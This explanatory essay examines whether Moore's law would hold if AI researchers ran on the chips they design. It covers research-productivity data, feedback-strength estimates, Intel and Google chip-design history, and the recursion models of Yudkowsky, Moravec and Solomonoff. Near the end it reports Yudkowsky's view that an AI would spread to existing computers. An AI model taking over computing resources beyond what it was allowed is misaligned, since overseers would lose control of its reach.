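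Because the growth rate hardly changed, the result for chips depends almost entirely on the count of researchers, which is uncertain. A version of the abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* gives an increase of more than 25-fold. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the 18-fold figure includes all of the firms' research, although only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues removed research on other subjects, the increase fell to eightfold.

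Guzey and colleagues then show how further assumptions could remove the eightfold increase. They suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research went to things like sensors and solar cells, that the best talent moved into software and left the average researcher only a quarter as productive as before, and that firms grew old and slow enough to double the work needed for each improvement. Together, these assumptions turn the eightfold increase into a halving. Guzey and colleagues do not believe this result, and call it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The reduction to eightfold uses patent data, while the other steps use numbers chosen for illustration. The best estimate is still an increase of between eightfold and 25-fold, and all of that range implies a steep fall in research productivity.

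They also object to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because a chip gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. The same data therefore support two opposite conclusions, which is another case of underconstraint. For a forecaster, the dispute is mostly about words, because both definitions imply the same amount of research for each doubling. Bloom and colleagues admit that theirs is "just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

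The forecast depends on why research productivity has declined. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suspects that in science generally, social factors dilute the average researcher's contribution about as fast as institutions add researchers. The less cynical explanation, he writes, is that the easy discoveries came first. Either would produce the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. If physics makes each new generation of chips harder to design, AIs doing the research will face the same difficulty. If the cause is crowded organisations and a shortage of exceptional people, a laboratory that can copy its best AI researcher might avoid much of the decline.

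The spending figures may also be partly an effect of the curve. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel could have adjusted its research budget to keep up with the pace the industry expected, so that chips improved smoothly even though improving them became harder at an uneven rate. The steadiness of Moore's law would then be better evidence of how Intel budgeted than of how the technology progresses.

### Relations that survive a change

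The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained in 1944 why some well-measured relations are fragile. By driving a car on a flat, dry road, you can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on throttle position. This relation is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't show how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as some part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold when the engine is worn or replaced. Haavelmo called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it keeps holding while other parts of the system change.

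Autonomy is therefore different from accuracy. More test drives on the same road would make the throttle curve more accurate, but no better at predicting the car's speed with another engine.

Yudkowsky cites the *Lucas critique*, a related argument about economic policy, as a reason to distrust surface trends. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. Economists had observed it while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying, in order to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976, with inflation and unemployment both high, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model meant to predict the effects of a new policy should start from things the policy does not change, such as people's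 preferences and the available technology.

Moore's law could break without chip researchers changing their expectations. Replacing human engineers with faster ones is closer to changing the engine in Haavelmo's car. Yudkowsky thinks that chips get harder to improve along some difficulty curve, and that the dates of Moore's law reflect how quickly human engineers moved along it.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law kept the same pace even after a thousand-dollar computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Kurzweil was improvising and may have changed his mind since. The argument depends on a coincidence,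 because nothing in the physics of chips would make them harder to design just when AI systems began designing them.

A relation will still hold after a change in who does the research only if everything it treats as constant stays the same, so anything that differs between the old and new researchers has to be a variable. The relation between computing power and the date fails this test because its slope depends on the speed and number of researchers. A relation between computing power and research effort is more likely to hold. One of its constants is how much more research each doubling takes than the one before, and to the extent that this comes from physics, it would be the same for human and machine researchers.

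Nobody observes the difficulty of chip design directly, so a forecaster has to infer it from the human record. In that record, effort grew because firms hired more people, all of whom thought at about the same speed. Bloom and colleagues' measure therefore shows roughly what happened as the industry added researchers. Applying it to researchers who think ten times as fast assumes that the gain in speed is worth the same as ten times as many people, but it could be worth more or less.

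The best evidence would come from a period when the speed of research changed for reasons unrelated to the progress of chips, as military orders changed for reasons unrelated to cost. No such period exists for the speed of human thought, but the speed of the engineers' tools has changed a great deal because chip designers have long depended on computers. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, Intel's largest Core i7 processor had more than two billion transistors, too many for people to lay out without computers.

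## Measuring how much computers already speed up chip research

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Overcoming Bias in 2008, thought that this dependence on computers undermined Yudkowsky's argument. Engineers design each generation of chips on machines that contain the previous one. If better chips speed up chip design, they have done so for decades, and the measured trend already includes the effect, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds this feedback counts it twice.

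Yudkowsky thought the existing feedback was too weak to matter. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he compares it to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises once, to $100,500 a year, and stays there. An investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest increases their holdings by 4% every year. One could tell which kind of investor a person is by giving them $10,000 and watching their later income, which would keep rising only if they habitually invest part of any new money.

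### Computers from 1998 and 2018

Yudkowsky applied the same test to Intel. He imagined giving its engineers in 2008 computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the technology, and asked how much sooner the next doubling would arrive. He also asked how much later it would arrive if they had only computers from 1998. Starting from a doubling time of eighteen months, he guessed roughly seventeen months with the 2018 machines and nineteen with the 1998 ones. He thought anyone who expected the 2018 machines to cut the doubling time to 1.8 months would be far off.

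Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had. He based his guess on Intel's budget, supposing that the company spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories, so a shortage of computing power probably wasn't holding its engineers back. When a commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, he replied that Intel would link many of the old machines together and hardly notice the cost. He acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

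The correction came from Jed, a commenter who said he had spent two years running an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area, which develops manufacturing methods. Jed thought that more computing power sped up progress, probably close to linearly, and that "the multiplier is not small".

His first example was the search for critical paths, the slow chains of logic that limit a chip's speed. Engineers find these paths by simulation, and they must leave a wider safety margin when the simulation is cruder. When they shrink a design for a new manufacturing process, the critical paths also change in ways that are hard to predict. Jed doubted that Intel could make up for slower processors by using more of them, because few programmers could write software that ran well on many processors, and changing such software was even harder.

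Yudkowsky asked Jed for a rough figure. Jed instead imagined an Intel that always had computers from ten years in the future, and he considered chip design and manufacturing separately. He was moderately sure that design cycles would speed up almost in proportion to computing power, which would make them hundreds of times faster. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing a new process takes many physical experiments that faster computers often wouldn't shorten. He therefore assumed, "very conservatively", that these computers would not speed up process development at all.

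On that assumption, Intel could have redesigned its chips hundreds of times faster without fitting any more transistors on them. Jed saw little economic sense in releasing similar chips at that rate. He expected Intel to use fast simulation to try more radical designs instead, such as chips with much more internal parallelism (only about a tenth of a chip's devices changed state on each clock tick). Moore's law in the strict sense would hardly have changed, although the chips might have become much faster. Yudkowsky could therefore have been roughly right about transistor counts but wrong about how much the engineers relied on computing power.

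Jed's second example suggests that his assumption about manufacturing was probably too strict. A man who later worked for him had found a way to watch a running chip through an electron microscope, using control software he largely wrote himself. The tool revealed the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Jed wrote that the whole curve would have a different exponent if computers helped process development as much as they helped design, but he called this a very big "if".

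Yudkowsky said he had not known that Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations. He asked whether Moore's law should slow down now that single processors had stopped getting faster, if Intel needed ever faster ones. Jed answered that programmers had gradually learned to spread structured computations over dozens of processors with little loss, so Intel could probably keep most of its pace. Another commenter thought this unlikely because parallel software would have to improve at just the right rate to replace the lost gains in processor speed. If it improved more slowly, Moore's law would slow down, and if it improved faster, Intel could speed up progress by buying more machines.

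### Turning the guesses into a number

The question, Yudkowsky told Hanson, was whether a large change in Intel's computers would "tremendously" change its pace or have "only small fractional effects". Hanson replied that he did not know where one ended and the other began. *Feedback strength* puts a number on the difference. It is the percentage change in the rate of progress caused by a one percent change in the technology that progress produces. For larger changes, the forecaster expresses both as ratios and takes logarithms:

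feedback strength = ln(new rate ÷ old rate) / ln(new technology ÷ old technology)

Ten years of doubling every eighteen months makes computers about 100 times faster. A doubling time of seventeen months instead of eighteen raises the rate of progress by a factor of 18/17. Yudkowsky's guess about the 2018 computers therefore gives

ln(18/17) / ln(100) = 0.057 / 4.605 = 0.012.

His guess about the 1998 computers gives almost the same number. Jed estimates a value close to 1 for design cycles and assumes 0 for process development. The value for researchers who themselves run on the chips is 1.

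Even a strength of 0.012 has a visible effect if it operates for long enough. Suppose that each doubling is no harder than the one before and that the number of researchers stays the same. The doubling time then shortens by the same amount every year. With a feedback strength of *f*, the doubling time in months after *t* years is

18 − 12 × ln(2) × f × t.

For *f* = 0.012, it shortens by about 0.1 months per year and reaches 14 months after forty years. Slightly larger values of *f* have much larger effects.

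| Feedback strength | Doubling time with computers 100 times faster | Doubling time after forty years of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 17 months | 14 months |
| 0.025 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 1.4 months |
| 0.1 | 11 months | Reaches zero after 22 years |

The doubling time of transistor counts did not shrink like this, but the feedback may still have been more than tiny, because the table is calculated as if chips never got harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell steeply, and it would have fallen further without the help researchers got from better computers.

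By their estimate, research productivity fell 18-fold while transistor counts rose roughly a million-fold, so it fell by about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in chips. Perhaps harder problems reduced it by 0.21% and better computers raised it by 0.01%, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess. Or perhaps harder problems reduced it by 0.7% and better computers raised it by 0.5%. Both pairs fit the same trend, so nobody can tell from the trend alone how much better computers speed up chip research. Hanson had made the general point in the debate that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate.

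Yudkowsky instead used the two possibilities to consider why Moore's law was exponential. If the pace of Intel's research depended heavily on the computers it produced, that might be the reason. If the computers had little influence, there had to be another reason, perhaps the way Intel set its research budget.

Yudkowsky's method of estimating the strength from budgets has an economic justification. A firm that spends its research money well keeps buying computers until another dollar spent on them would add no more research than another dollar spent on salaries. If doubling everything the firm uses would also double its research, then 1% more computing raises research output by roughly 1% multiplied by computing's share of the budget. A strength of 0.012 would then fit a firm that spends 1.2% of its research budget on computers. But in 2008 Intel could buy only more computers, not the faster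 ones that would exist in 2018. If Jed was right that extra machines were a poor substitute for faster ones, the budget share understates what the sealed boxes would have been worth.

The budget argument also works only for small changes, and a hundredfold change in computing power is large. Suppose engineers spend one month of each eighteen-month cycle waiting for simulations. Computers 100 times faster would remove almost all of that wait, shortening the cycle to about seventeen months, which is Yudkowsky's figure. Computers 100 times slower would need 100 months to run the same simulations. The engineers would run fewer and cruder ones, but the delay could still easily be much longer than a month. Yudkowsky's guess about the 2018 machines may therefore be reasonable even if his guess about the 1998 machines is much too low.

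### What better tools did at Intel

The history of design automation, the use of software to design chips, gives some direct evidence. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) is a first-hand account. In the 1970s, Intel's engineers designed mostly with pencil and paper and could simulate circuits of up to a few hundred transistors. Each major new processor then had about four times as many transistors as the one before. Intel could not expand its engineering staff at that rate, so at each step it automated whichever task had become the most laborious.

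For the 386 processor of 1985, software arranged the standard logic blocks using simulated annealing, a method that tries random rearrangements and gradually accepts fewer of those that make the layout worse. For the 486 of 1989, programs turned a written description of the control logic directly into a layout. About 100 people designed that chip, which had 1.2 million transistors, and Gelsinger and colleagues think the team would have had to be much larger without these programs. Engineers still laid out by hand the path that data takes through the chip, because they could make it denser and faster than the software could.

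This history supports Tyler's claim that the loop existed. The team was eager to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines, and Gelsinger and colleagues credit growing computing power with a "very significant productivity gain" from the 1990s on. Intel also tests new generations of its processors on real design work and links their higher throughput to better design cycles and a shorter time to market, though it has a commercial reason to publicise such results.

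Design software and methods improved along with the hardware. During the Pentium project, some training and a set of automation tools tripled the productivity of layout designers within weeks. Another new program checked circuits against their specifications mathematically, which replaced simulation for that purpose and took a fraction of the computing time. Engineers who had to go back to ten-year-old computers would still know how to use these methods. Yudkowsky's test measures only the effect of changing the hardware, so it understates the total contribution of design automation.

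Tyler thought the test was too narrow for another reason. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but argued that they also helped people elsewhere who wrote design software, developed other components or put useful information online, and that Intel benefited from this work. Gelsinger and colleagues report that much of Intel's early design software came from a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which supports his point. A fairer test would give everyone in the economy computers from 1998 or 2018. It would probably yield a higher feedback strength, but nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

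Tyler also pointed out that culture and machines make the difference between mud huts and skyscrapers. That compares having tools with having none, so it does not measure how much further improvements would help. For example, nobody could design a modern processor without computers, but doubling the computers' speed might shorten the work only slightly.

Intel's more recent figures show that harder problems used up extra computing power. According to Gelsinger and colleagues, the work of checking a whole processor's logic grew faster than the processor itself, and simulations for it used more than 80% of the design computing. Stettler and Krishnapura (2016), in *Moore's Law*, report that Intel's computing capacity for chip design had grown 46-fold since 2004. Over about the same period, the number of transistors in the processors they compare grew only ninefold, from 150 million to 1.35 billion.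 That is one doubling every three and a half years, although comparing two chips is a crude way to measure the trend. Intel was using about five times as much computing per transistor, yet progress had not sped up.

Stettler and Krishnapura, who both worked for Intel, explain where much of the demand came from. Until about 2006, an engineer could simulate a transistor on a desktop workstation in minutes or hours. Ten years later, transistors had more complicated shapes, and engineers looking further ahead were studying devices so small that one stray atom could disturb the current. Simulating such a device required quantum physics. One standard set of ten calculations would have taken nearly fifteen years on a single processor core, but took about a day on 20,000 cores. Intel was therefore able to substitute many processors for a faster one, though using 20,000 times as many cores made the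 calculations only about 5,500 times faster.

Manufacturers also rely on computers to print the chips. They have long printed features smaller than the wavelength of the light they use, so the pattern blurs. In computational lithography, software calculates a distorted pattern that will print in the right shape. Jed's assumption that computers contribute nothing to the manufacturing process is therefore wrong for modern chips.

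Stettler and Krishnapura go much further, claiming that keeping up with Moore's law would be impossible without supercomputers. Intel sells the processors used in those supercomputers, and Stettler and Krishnapura do not estimate how much slower progress would be with older machines. Still, their account suggests that returning to ten-year-old computers in 2016 would have delayed Intel by more than one month. It is weaker evidence about how much computers from ten years in the future would have sped Intel up, because physical experiments and factories would still have taken time.

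### AI as a chip designer

Computers have long carried out calculations that engineers chose, and AI systems now also make some of the design choices. An AI system could make chip design faster, improve the chip itself, or speed up the development of manufacturing. Even much faster design may not make the next chip arrive sooner if the factory is not ready to make it. A better layout can make a chip faster or more efficient without shrinking its transistors, but transistor density cannot keep rising for long unless manufacturing improves.

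Google's best-known work in this field is on floorplanning, which means deciding where to place a chip's large blocks. Its researchers trained a system by reinforcement learning, scoring each of the many layouts it tried, and published the method in *Nature* in 2021. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and reports that Google used the method for three generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running AI.

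Other chip-design researchers dispute that the method beats older software, including simulated annealing, which Intel had already used on the 386. Google's decision to manufacture the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it is poor evidence of feedback because Google might have had equally good chips just as soon with conventional tools. Forecasters need to know the gain over the best existing software, which the two sides disagree about.

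AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and runs automatic tests to select the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that one of AlphaEvolve's proposals, a change to an arithmetic circuit, had gone into the design of an upcoming TPU after engineers verified that the circuit still worked correctly. The change improves the quality of the chip, but Google did not report how much it affects the whole chip's speed.

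Google DeepMind did give figures for a software gain. AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a 1% improvement equals about eight days of progress. Gemini had helped speed up the training of its successors, which is a feedback loop, but the feedback will be sustained only if each improved model finds further gains and those gains don't shrink too quickly.

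Google appears to have made such work routine. In a report on AlphaEvolve's first year, Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". According to FeedBagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a short summary of the announcement, the system took two days to find good rules for what to keep in a chip's fast local memory, work that had previously taken people months. This saved a lot of design time on one task, but the chip would be ready sooner only if the rest of the project had been waiting for those rules, and it does not speed up manufacturing.

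All these figures come from Google, and none of them compares the time a whole chip project takes with and without AI. They show that AI systems contribute to the chips they run on, but they can't be used to estimate how strong this feedback is. A useful measurement would follow similar chip projects with different access to AI and record how good each chip was and how long it took to get from the first specification to working silicon.

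### When the objection holds

Tyler was right that a fitted trend includes any feedback that operated while people were measuring it. If each doubling of computing power keeps helping engineers by the same proportion, and staff numbers and the difficulty of the problems keep growing as before, the extended line already contains the right amount of feedback. Someone who then shortened its doubling time from eighteen months to fourteen because of a feedback strength of 0.012 would count the feedback twice, which is the mistake Tyler described.

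The trend already includes some automation of new tasks. At Intel, software took over much of the layout and then part of the logic design, and the engineers moved on to the work that remained. So a forecaster can't justify predicting a break in the trend just by showing that AI has automated another step. For the trend to break, machines would have to take over research faster than they did in the past, or take over the work that engineers used to move on to.

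In either case, the feedback strength would rise. Suppose the strength had been 0.012 and problems had been getting harder just fast enough to cancel it, so that the doubling time stayed at eighteen months with a constant number of engineers. Machines then take on more of the research, which raises the strength to 0.05, while problems keep getting harder at the same rate. The difference of 0.038 would shorten the doubling time by about a third of a month each year, to just under fifteen months after a decade. The fitted line would still give eighteen months, because its slope comes from years when people did more of the research.

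## Replacing calendar time with researcher time

At a feedback strength of 0.05, the researchers are still people who get some help from their machines. The strength rises to 1 if the researchers are software running on the chips they design, because doubling the chips' speed then doubles the researchers' speed. *Sustained Strong Recursion* models this case with one change to an ordinary trend.

Call the trend *R*, for research. It gives computing power *S* after *t* calendar years:

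S = R(t).

Yudkowsky replaces the date with researcher time *y*, so that S = R(y). While people do the research, *y* equals *t* and the forecast stays the same. When the researchers move onto chips that run them at human speed, *S* is 1. From then on, each calendar year contains *S* researcher years, so researcher time passes at the rate *S*:

dy/dt = S = R(y).

The curve that used to give computing power on a certain date now also sets how fast the researchers' time passes.

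### One bond or compound interest

The same substitution turns ordinary earnings into compound interest. For the man in Yudkowsky's example who buys a single bond, total earnings after *t* years are 100,500*t* dollars instead of 100,000*t*, which is still a straight line. The investor who keeps reinvesting has holdings *y* that start at $100,000 and grow at a rate set by their own size:

dy/dt = 0.04y, so y = 100,000 × e^(0.04t).

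Buying bonds regularly is not enough to produce this effect. A man who buys a $100 bond every year, whatever he earns, would gain almost nothing in the long run from a $10,000 windfall. If he instead reinvested 0.1% of everything he earned, his earnings would feed back into themselves, but so weakly that it would take a very long time to show.

Software that improves itself may also do so only once. For example, a compiler translates programs into machine instructions. If it can make programs faster, it can translate itself into a faster version. But that version produces the same translations, so repeating the process gains nothing.

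### Solving the eighteen-month case

The simplest way to solve the model is in steps. The researchers work for 18 months at human speed, produce chips that are twice as fast, and move onto them. The next doubling also takes 18 researcher months, but only nine calendar months. The one after that takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series adds up to

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

Yudkowsky gives this total in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, next to a differential equation that implies a shorter time. If computing power doubles every *D* months of researcher time, the equation is

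dy/dt = 2^(y/D).

Its solution, starting from *y* = 0, is

S = 1 / (1 − t × ln(2)/D).

The denominator reaches zero when *t* = *D*/ln(2). For *D* = 18, that is 18/0.693, or about 26 months.

The two answers differ because of when the researchers get faster chips. In the step version they wait for a full doubling, while in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately. They therefore speed up during the first generation and finish their first 18 months of work in 13 calendar months. Every later generation is shorter than in the step version by the same proportion. Real chips arrive in generations, so the step version is probably more realistic.

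| Doublings | Computing power | Months if it follows calendar time | Months in steps | Months with continuous upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 27.0 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 108 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 36.0 | 25.9 |

Computing power in the last two columns goes to infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky points out that this would require physics of a completely different character from the physics we know. The infinity comes from assuming that *R* stays exponential forever, so the model must fail at some point before computing power becomes infinite.

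A physical limit would change the height of the curve much more than its timing. If chips could double only 20 more times, computing power would level off at about a million times its starting value, but in the continuous version it would still reach that level in just under 26 months. So a forecaster who rejects the prediction of infinite computing power still has to explain what would slow the earlier doublings.

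### What the model implies for 1970

Yudkowsky had asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have kept to the same calendar dates if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970. In this model, it would not have. If the whole chip industry had started running on its own chips on 1 January 1970, with a prior doubling time of 18 months and continuous upgrades from then on, the first doubling would have come around the end of January 1971, five months early. The second would have come in August 1971 instead of January 1973, and the third in November 1971 instead of July 1974. The model breaks down by the beginning of March 1972.

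Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to believe such dates. He wrote in 2013 that the details of the argument could be wrong but that it still contained "an important hint" that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. Progress would then be at least roughly as fast as the old trend. He added that if research became harder quickly enough to prevent any speed-up, human engineers would have made slower than exponential progress, and they didn't.

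Yudkowsky supports this with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks minds could run a million times faster without exotic hardware. Such a mind would experience a year in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. He asks whether a civilisation of these minds would need another year and a half to produce its next chips.

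That seems very unlikely, so the example is a good argument against using the calendar alone. It is a weaker argument for the equation, because the equation implies a new generation of chips every 47 seconds, and nobody could build and run a factory that quickly with anything like current methods. The real interval is probably between 47 seconds and 18 months, and the thought experiment doesn't narrow that range.

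### Better chips and a long stall

*Sustained Strong Recursion* also applies the sealed-box test to researchers who run on chips. Suppose they receive chips six doublings ahead of their own, but not the knowledge of how to make them. Their own lives would seem much the same to them, except that the planets would appear to move more slowly. They would think 64 times as fast, so progress by the calendar would also be 64 times as fast, and a doubling would take about eight and a half days. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's human engineers chips slightly further ahead than these would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17.

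The effect also lasts. The researchers need nine years of their own time, or about seven calendar weeks, to learn to make chips as good as the ones they received. If they had started at human speed without those chips, they would have needed almost 26 months to reach that point.

In the other test case, Yudkowsky supposed that in a world of human engineers, chips would stop improving in 2020 and start again only after a breakthrough in 2030. Chip speed would double eight times between 2008 and 2020, so researchers running on those chips would be working 256 times as fast when they reached the obstacle. The ten years of work needed for the breakthrough would take them about two weeks.

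A stall delays progress much more if it comes early. The same ten years of work would take seven and a half months after four doublings, but the full ten years if the stall came at the start. Yudkowsky's result also depends on faster chips speeding up the work needed to end the stall. They would not shorten the wait for a slow physical process.

### How the shape of the research curve matters

So far *R* has been exponential. A forecaster who thinks that computing power grows more slowly with research can use a power of researcher time instead. Suppose engineers have worked on chips for 20 years before they move onto them, and that computing power is

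R(y) = (y/20)^p.

Here *y* includes the first 20 years, so computing power starts at 1. The exponent *p* controls how much further research helps. When *p* is 1, doubling the total research time doubles computing power.

| *p* | Computing power after 20 more years of human research | After 20 more years with researchers on the chips | Later course with researchers on the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
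| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Rises in a straight line |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | Doubles every 14 years |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | Diverges after 200 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 8.0 | Diverges after 40 years |
| 2 | 4.0 | Infinite | Diverges after 20 years |

For any *p* below 1, computing power grows as a power of calendar time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When *p* is exactly 1, computing power grows exponentially, and when *p* is above 1, it diverges after 20/(*p* − 1) years. Over a few decades, though, it makes little difference whether *p* is exactly 1 or slightly above it. After 20 years, the curve for *p* = 1.1 is only slightly above the curve for *p* = 1, even though it goes to infinity after 200 years.

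Hans Moravec reached this threshold by trial and error. In the short note *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he made computing power depend on the world's stock of knowledge. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. A better sorting method might halve the work, and a better circuit might double the number of components in the same space. If computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, the result is Yudkowsky's equation, which appeared nine years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

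Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often replaces older knowledge. He was surprised by how far he could weaken it before the divergence went away. The divergence disappeared when computing power was proportional to knowledge, but remained when computing power grew as the square of knowledge, which could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. He could not solve the cases in between at first, but *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that every exponent above 1 leads to divergence.

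Kurzweil's assumption puts the exponent exactly at the threshold of 1. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* treats computing power as proportional to accumulated knowledge. Kurzweil's reason is that useful techniques build up a little at a time. If knowledge also accumulates in proportion to computing power, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. Moravec and Kurzweil both gave plausible reasons for their assumptions, but such general reasons can't establish whether an exponent is above or below 1.

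Yudkowsky accepted that the substitution doesn't always produce explosive growth. In the comments he told Hanson that progress could stall "for a billion years" if *R* were flat or bounded. He also said that when returns are less than proportional, the new curve is slower than the original. That can be true only if the chips at first run the researchers below human speed. Researchers who always think at least as fast as people have at least as much time to work, so they can't fall behind the human curve, even when *p* is 0.5.

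### Earlier versions

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a similar model more than two decades before the debate. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a growing number of artificial researchers instead of faster ones. Write *c* for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines and starting at 1, *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *b* for the rate of spending on new machines. Then

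dc/dt = b × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

In this model, money buys machine researchers, and a larger research community lowers the cost of computing faster. Solomonoff set *A* so that the original community would halve the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and he treated ten thousand such machines as equal to the whole computer science community. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985, but only about 100 million after 40 more years of falling prices. At that point, spending ten million dollars a year gives *b* = 0.1, and *c* goes to infinity about 11 years later. Spending ten times as much shortens this to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21.

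Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually mean the equations are breaking down. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This is a sensible use of such a model, because *c* passes 100 about six weeks before the infinity, when the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. The calculation also assumes suitable software. Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which could take anywhere from one to 50 years.

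In an afterthought, he said his estimate of the hardware cost might be three to ten times too low. With prices halving every four years, that error alone would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as large a factor, because the parts of one large machine can communicate far better than human colleagues can.

Yudkowsky's own version dates from 1996. The mailing-list reply *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Leitl, 1996) quotes his claim that computing power doubles every two subjective years and so "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The four years are the sum of two, one, a half and so on, because each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. If the researchers' hardware were upgraded continuously, the total would be 2.9 years.

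Leitl replied that computing was already close to saturation, with memory hardly getting faster, and that larger programs used up most of the gain from new chips. His home computer from two generations earlier had started in about a second, ready for programming. His warning about saturation came much too early, but his complaint about software challenges the model's assumption that researchers get twice as much done on a chip twice as fast.

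Moravec's 1999 note also covers a gradual handover from people to machines, which he thought was the most realistic case. People keep working at a constant pace while computers add a contribution proportional to their power, so with both measured relative to the human effort,

dy/dt = 1 + S.

Suppose computers initially contribute 1% as much as people do, and human work alone would double computing power every 18 months. The model diverges after ten years. After nearly five years, computers contribute 10% as much as people, and the doubling time is still more than 16 months. The two contributions become equal only about a year and a half before the divergence. A chart of the first five years would look much like an ordinary Moore's law, so seeing no acceleration in it would be weak evidence against this model.

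### What the model leaves out

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, told Hanson that he meant the model as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a forecast or a plausible situation. He also called it a pessimistic projection, because it ignores nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. In 2008, he argued that extra speed can't make up for a lack of intelligence. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a human does in one. He expected someone to try modifying the software researchers to make them more intelligent, and the improved researchers to take this further. People could also create more researchers as computing became cheaper, which Hanson expected.

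Other simplifications make the model too fast. Yudkowsky assumed that everyone runs on the chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. He also assumed that robotics would give researchers sensors and manipulators fast enough to keep up with their thoughts. If these were the limiting factor, he would replace *R* with a curve for their progress and solve the same equation. For example, if they took 36 months to double in speed instead of 18, the model would diverge after 52 months instead of 26. He acknowledges in his 2013 report that sensors and manipulators have improved more slowly than computers.

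By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to contribute much to an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would matter more, and an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for someone to build a chip factory. The speed of individual processors had also barely risen since 2004. If Yudkowsky is right, the eighteen-month calculation describes a slow form of self-improvement that an AI would turn to only after exhausting faster ones.

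In 2008, Hanson objected to the structure of Yudkowsky's model. Even the simplest standard growth models contain capital, labour and a rate of investment, but Yudkowsky's has none of them as separate quantities. Solomonoff's model does include spending, and a hundredfold change in spending alters its time to divergence less than fivefold. Other omissions could matter more, since diminishing returns to research effort, for example, could remove the divergence altogether.

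Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky used "recursive" in two senses. One is that growth accelerates, in which case someone has to show that faster researchers would produce such growth. The other is that several factors each help the next one to grow, which may happen without any acceleration. For example, the bond investor's interest buys bonds and those bonds pay interest, but the holdings keep growing at 4% a year.

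Yudkowsky rejected both meanings and defined recursion as the difference between a system in which progress follows *F*(*t*) and one in which its rate follows *F*(*y*). This definition is precise, but by adopting it he concedes Hanson's main point, because the substitution leads to acceleration only for some curves. Hanson also noticed that the discussion of Intel contained no differential equations and seemed to return to the looser meaning.

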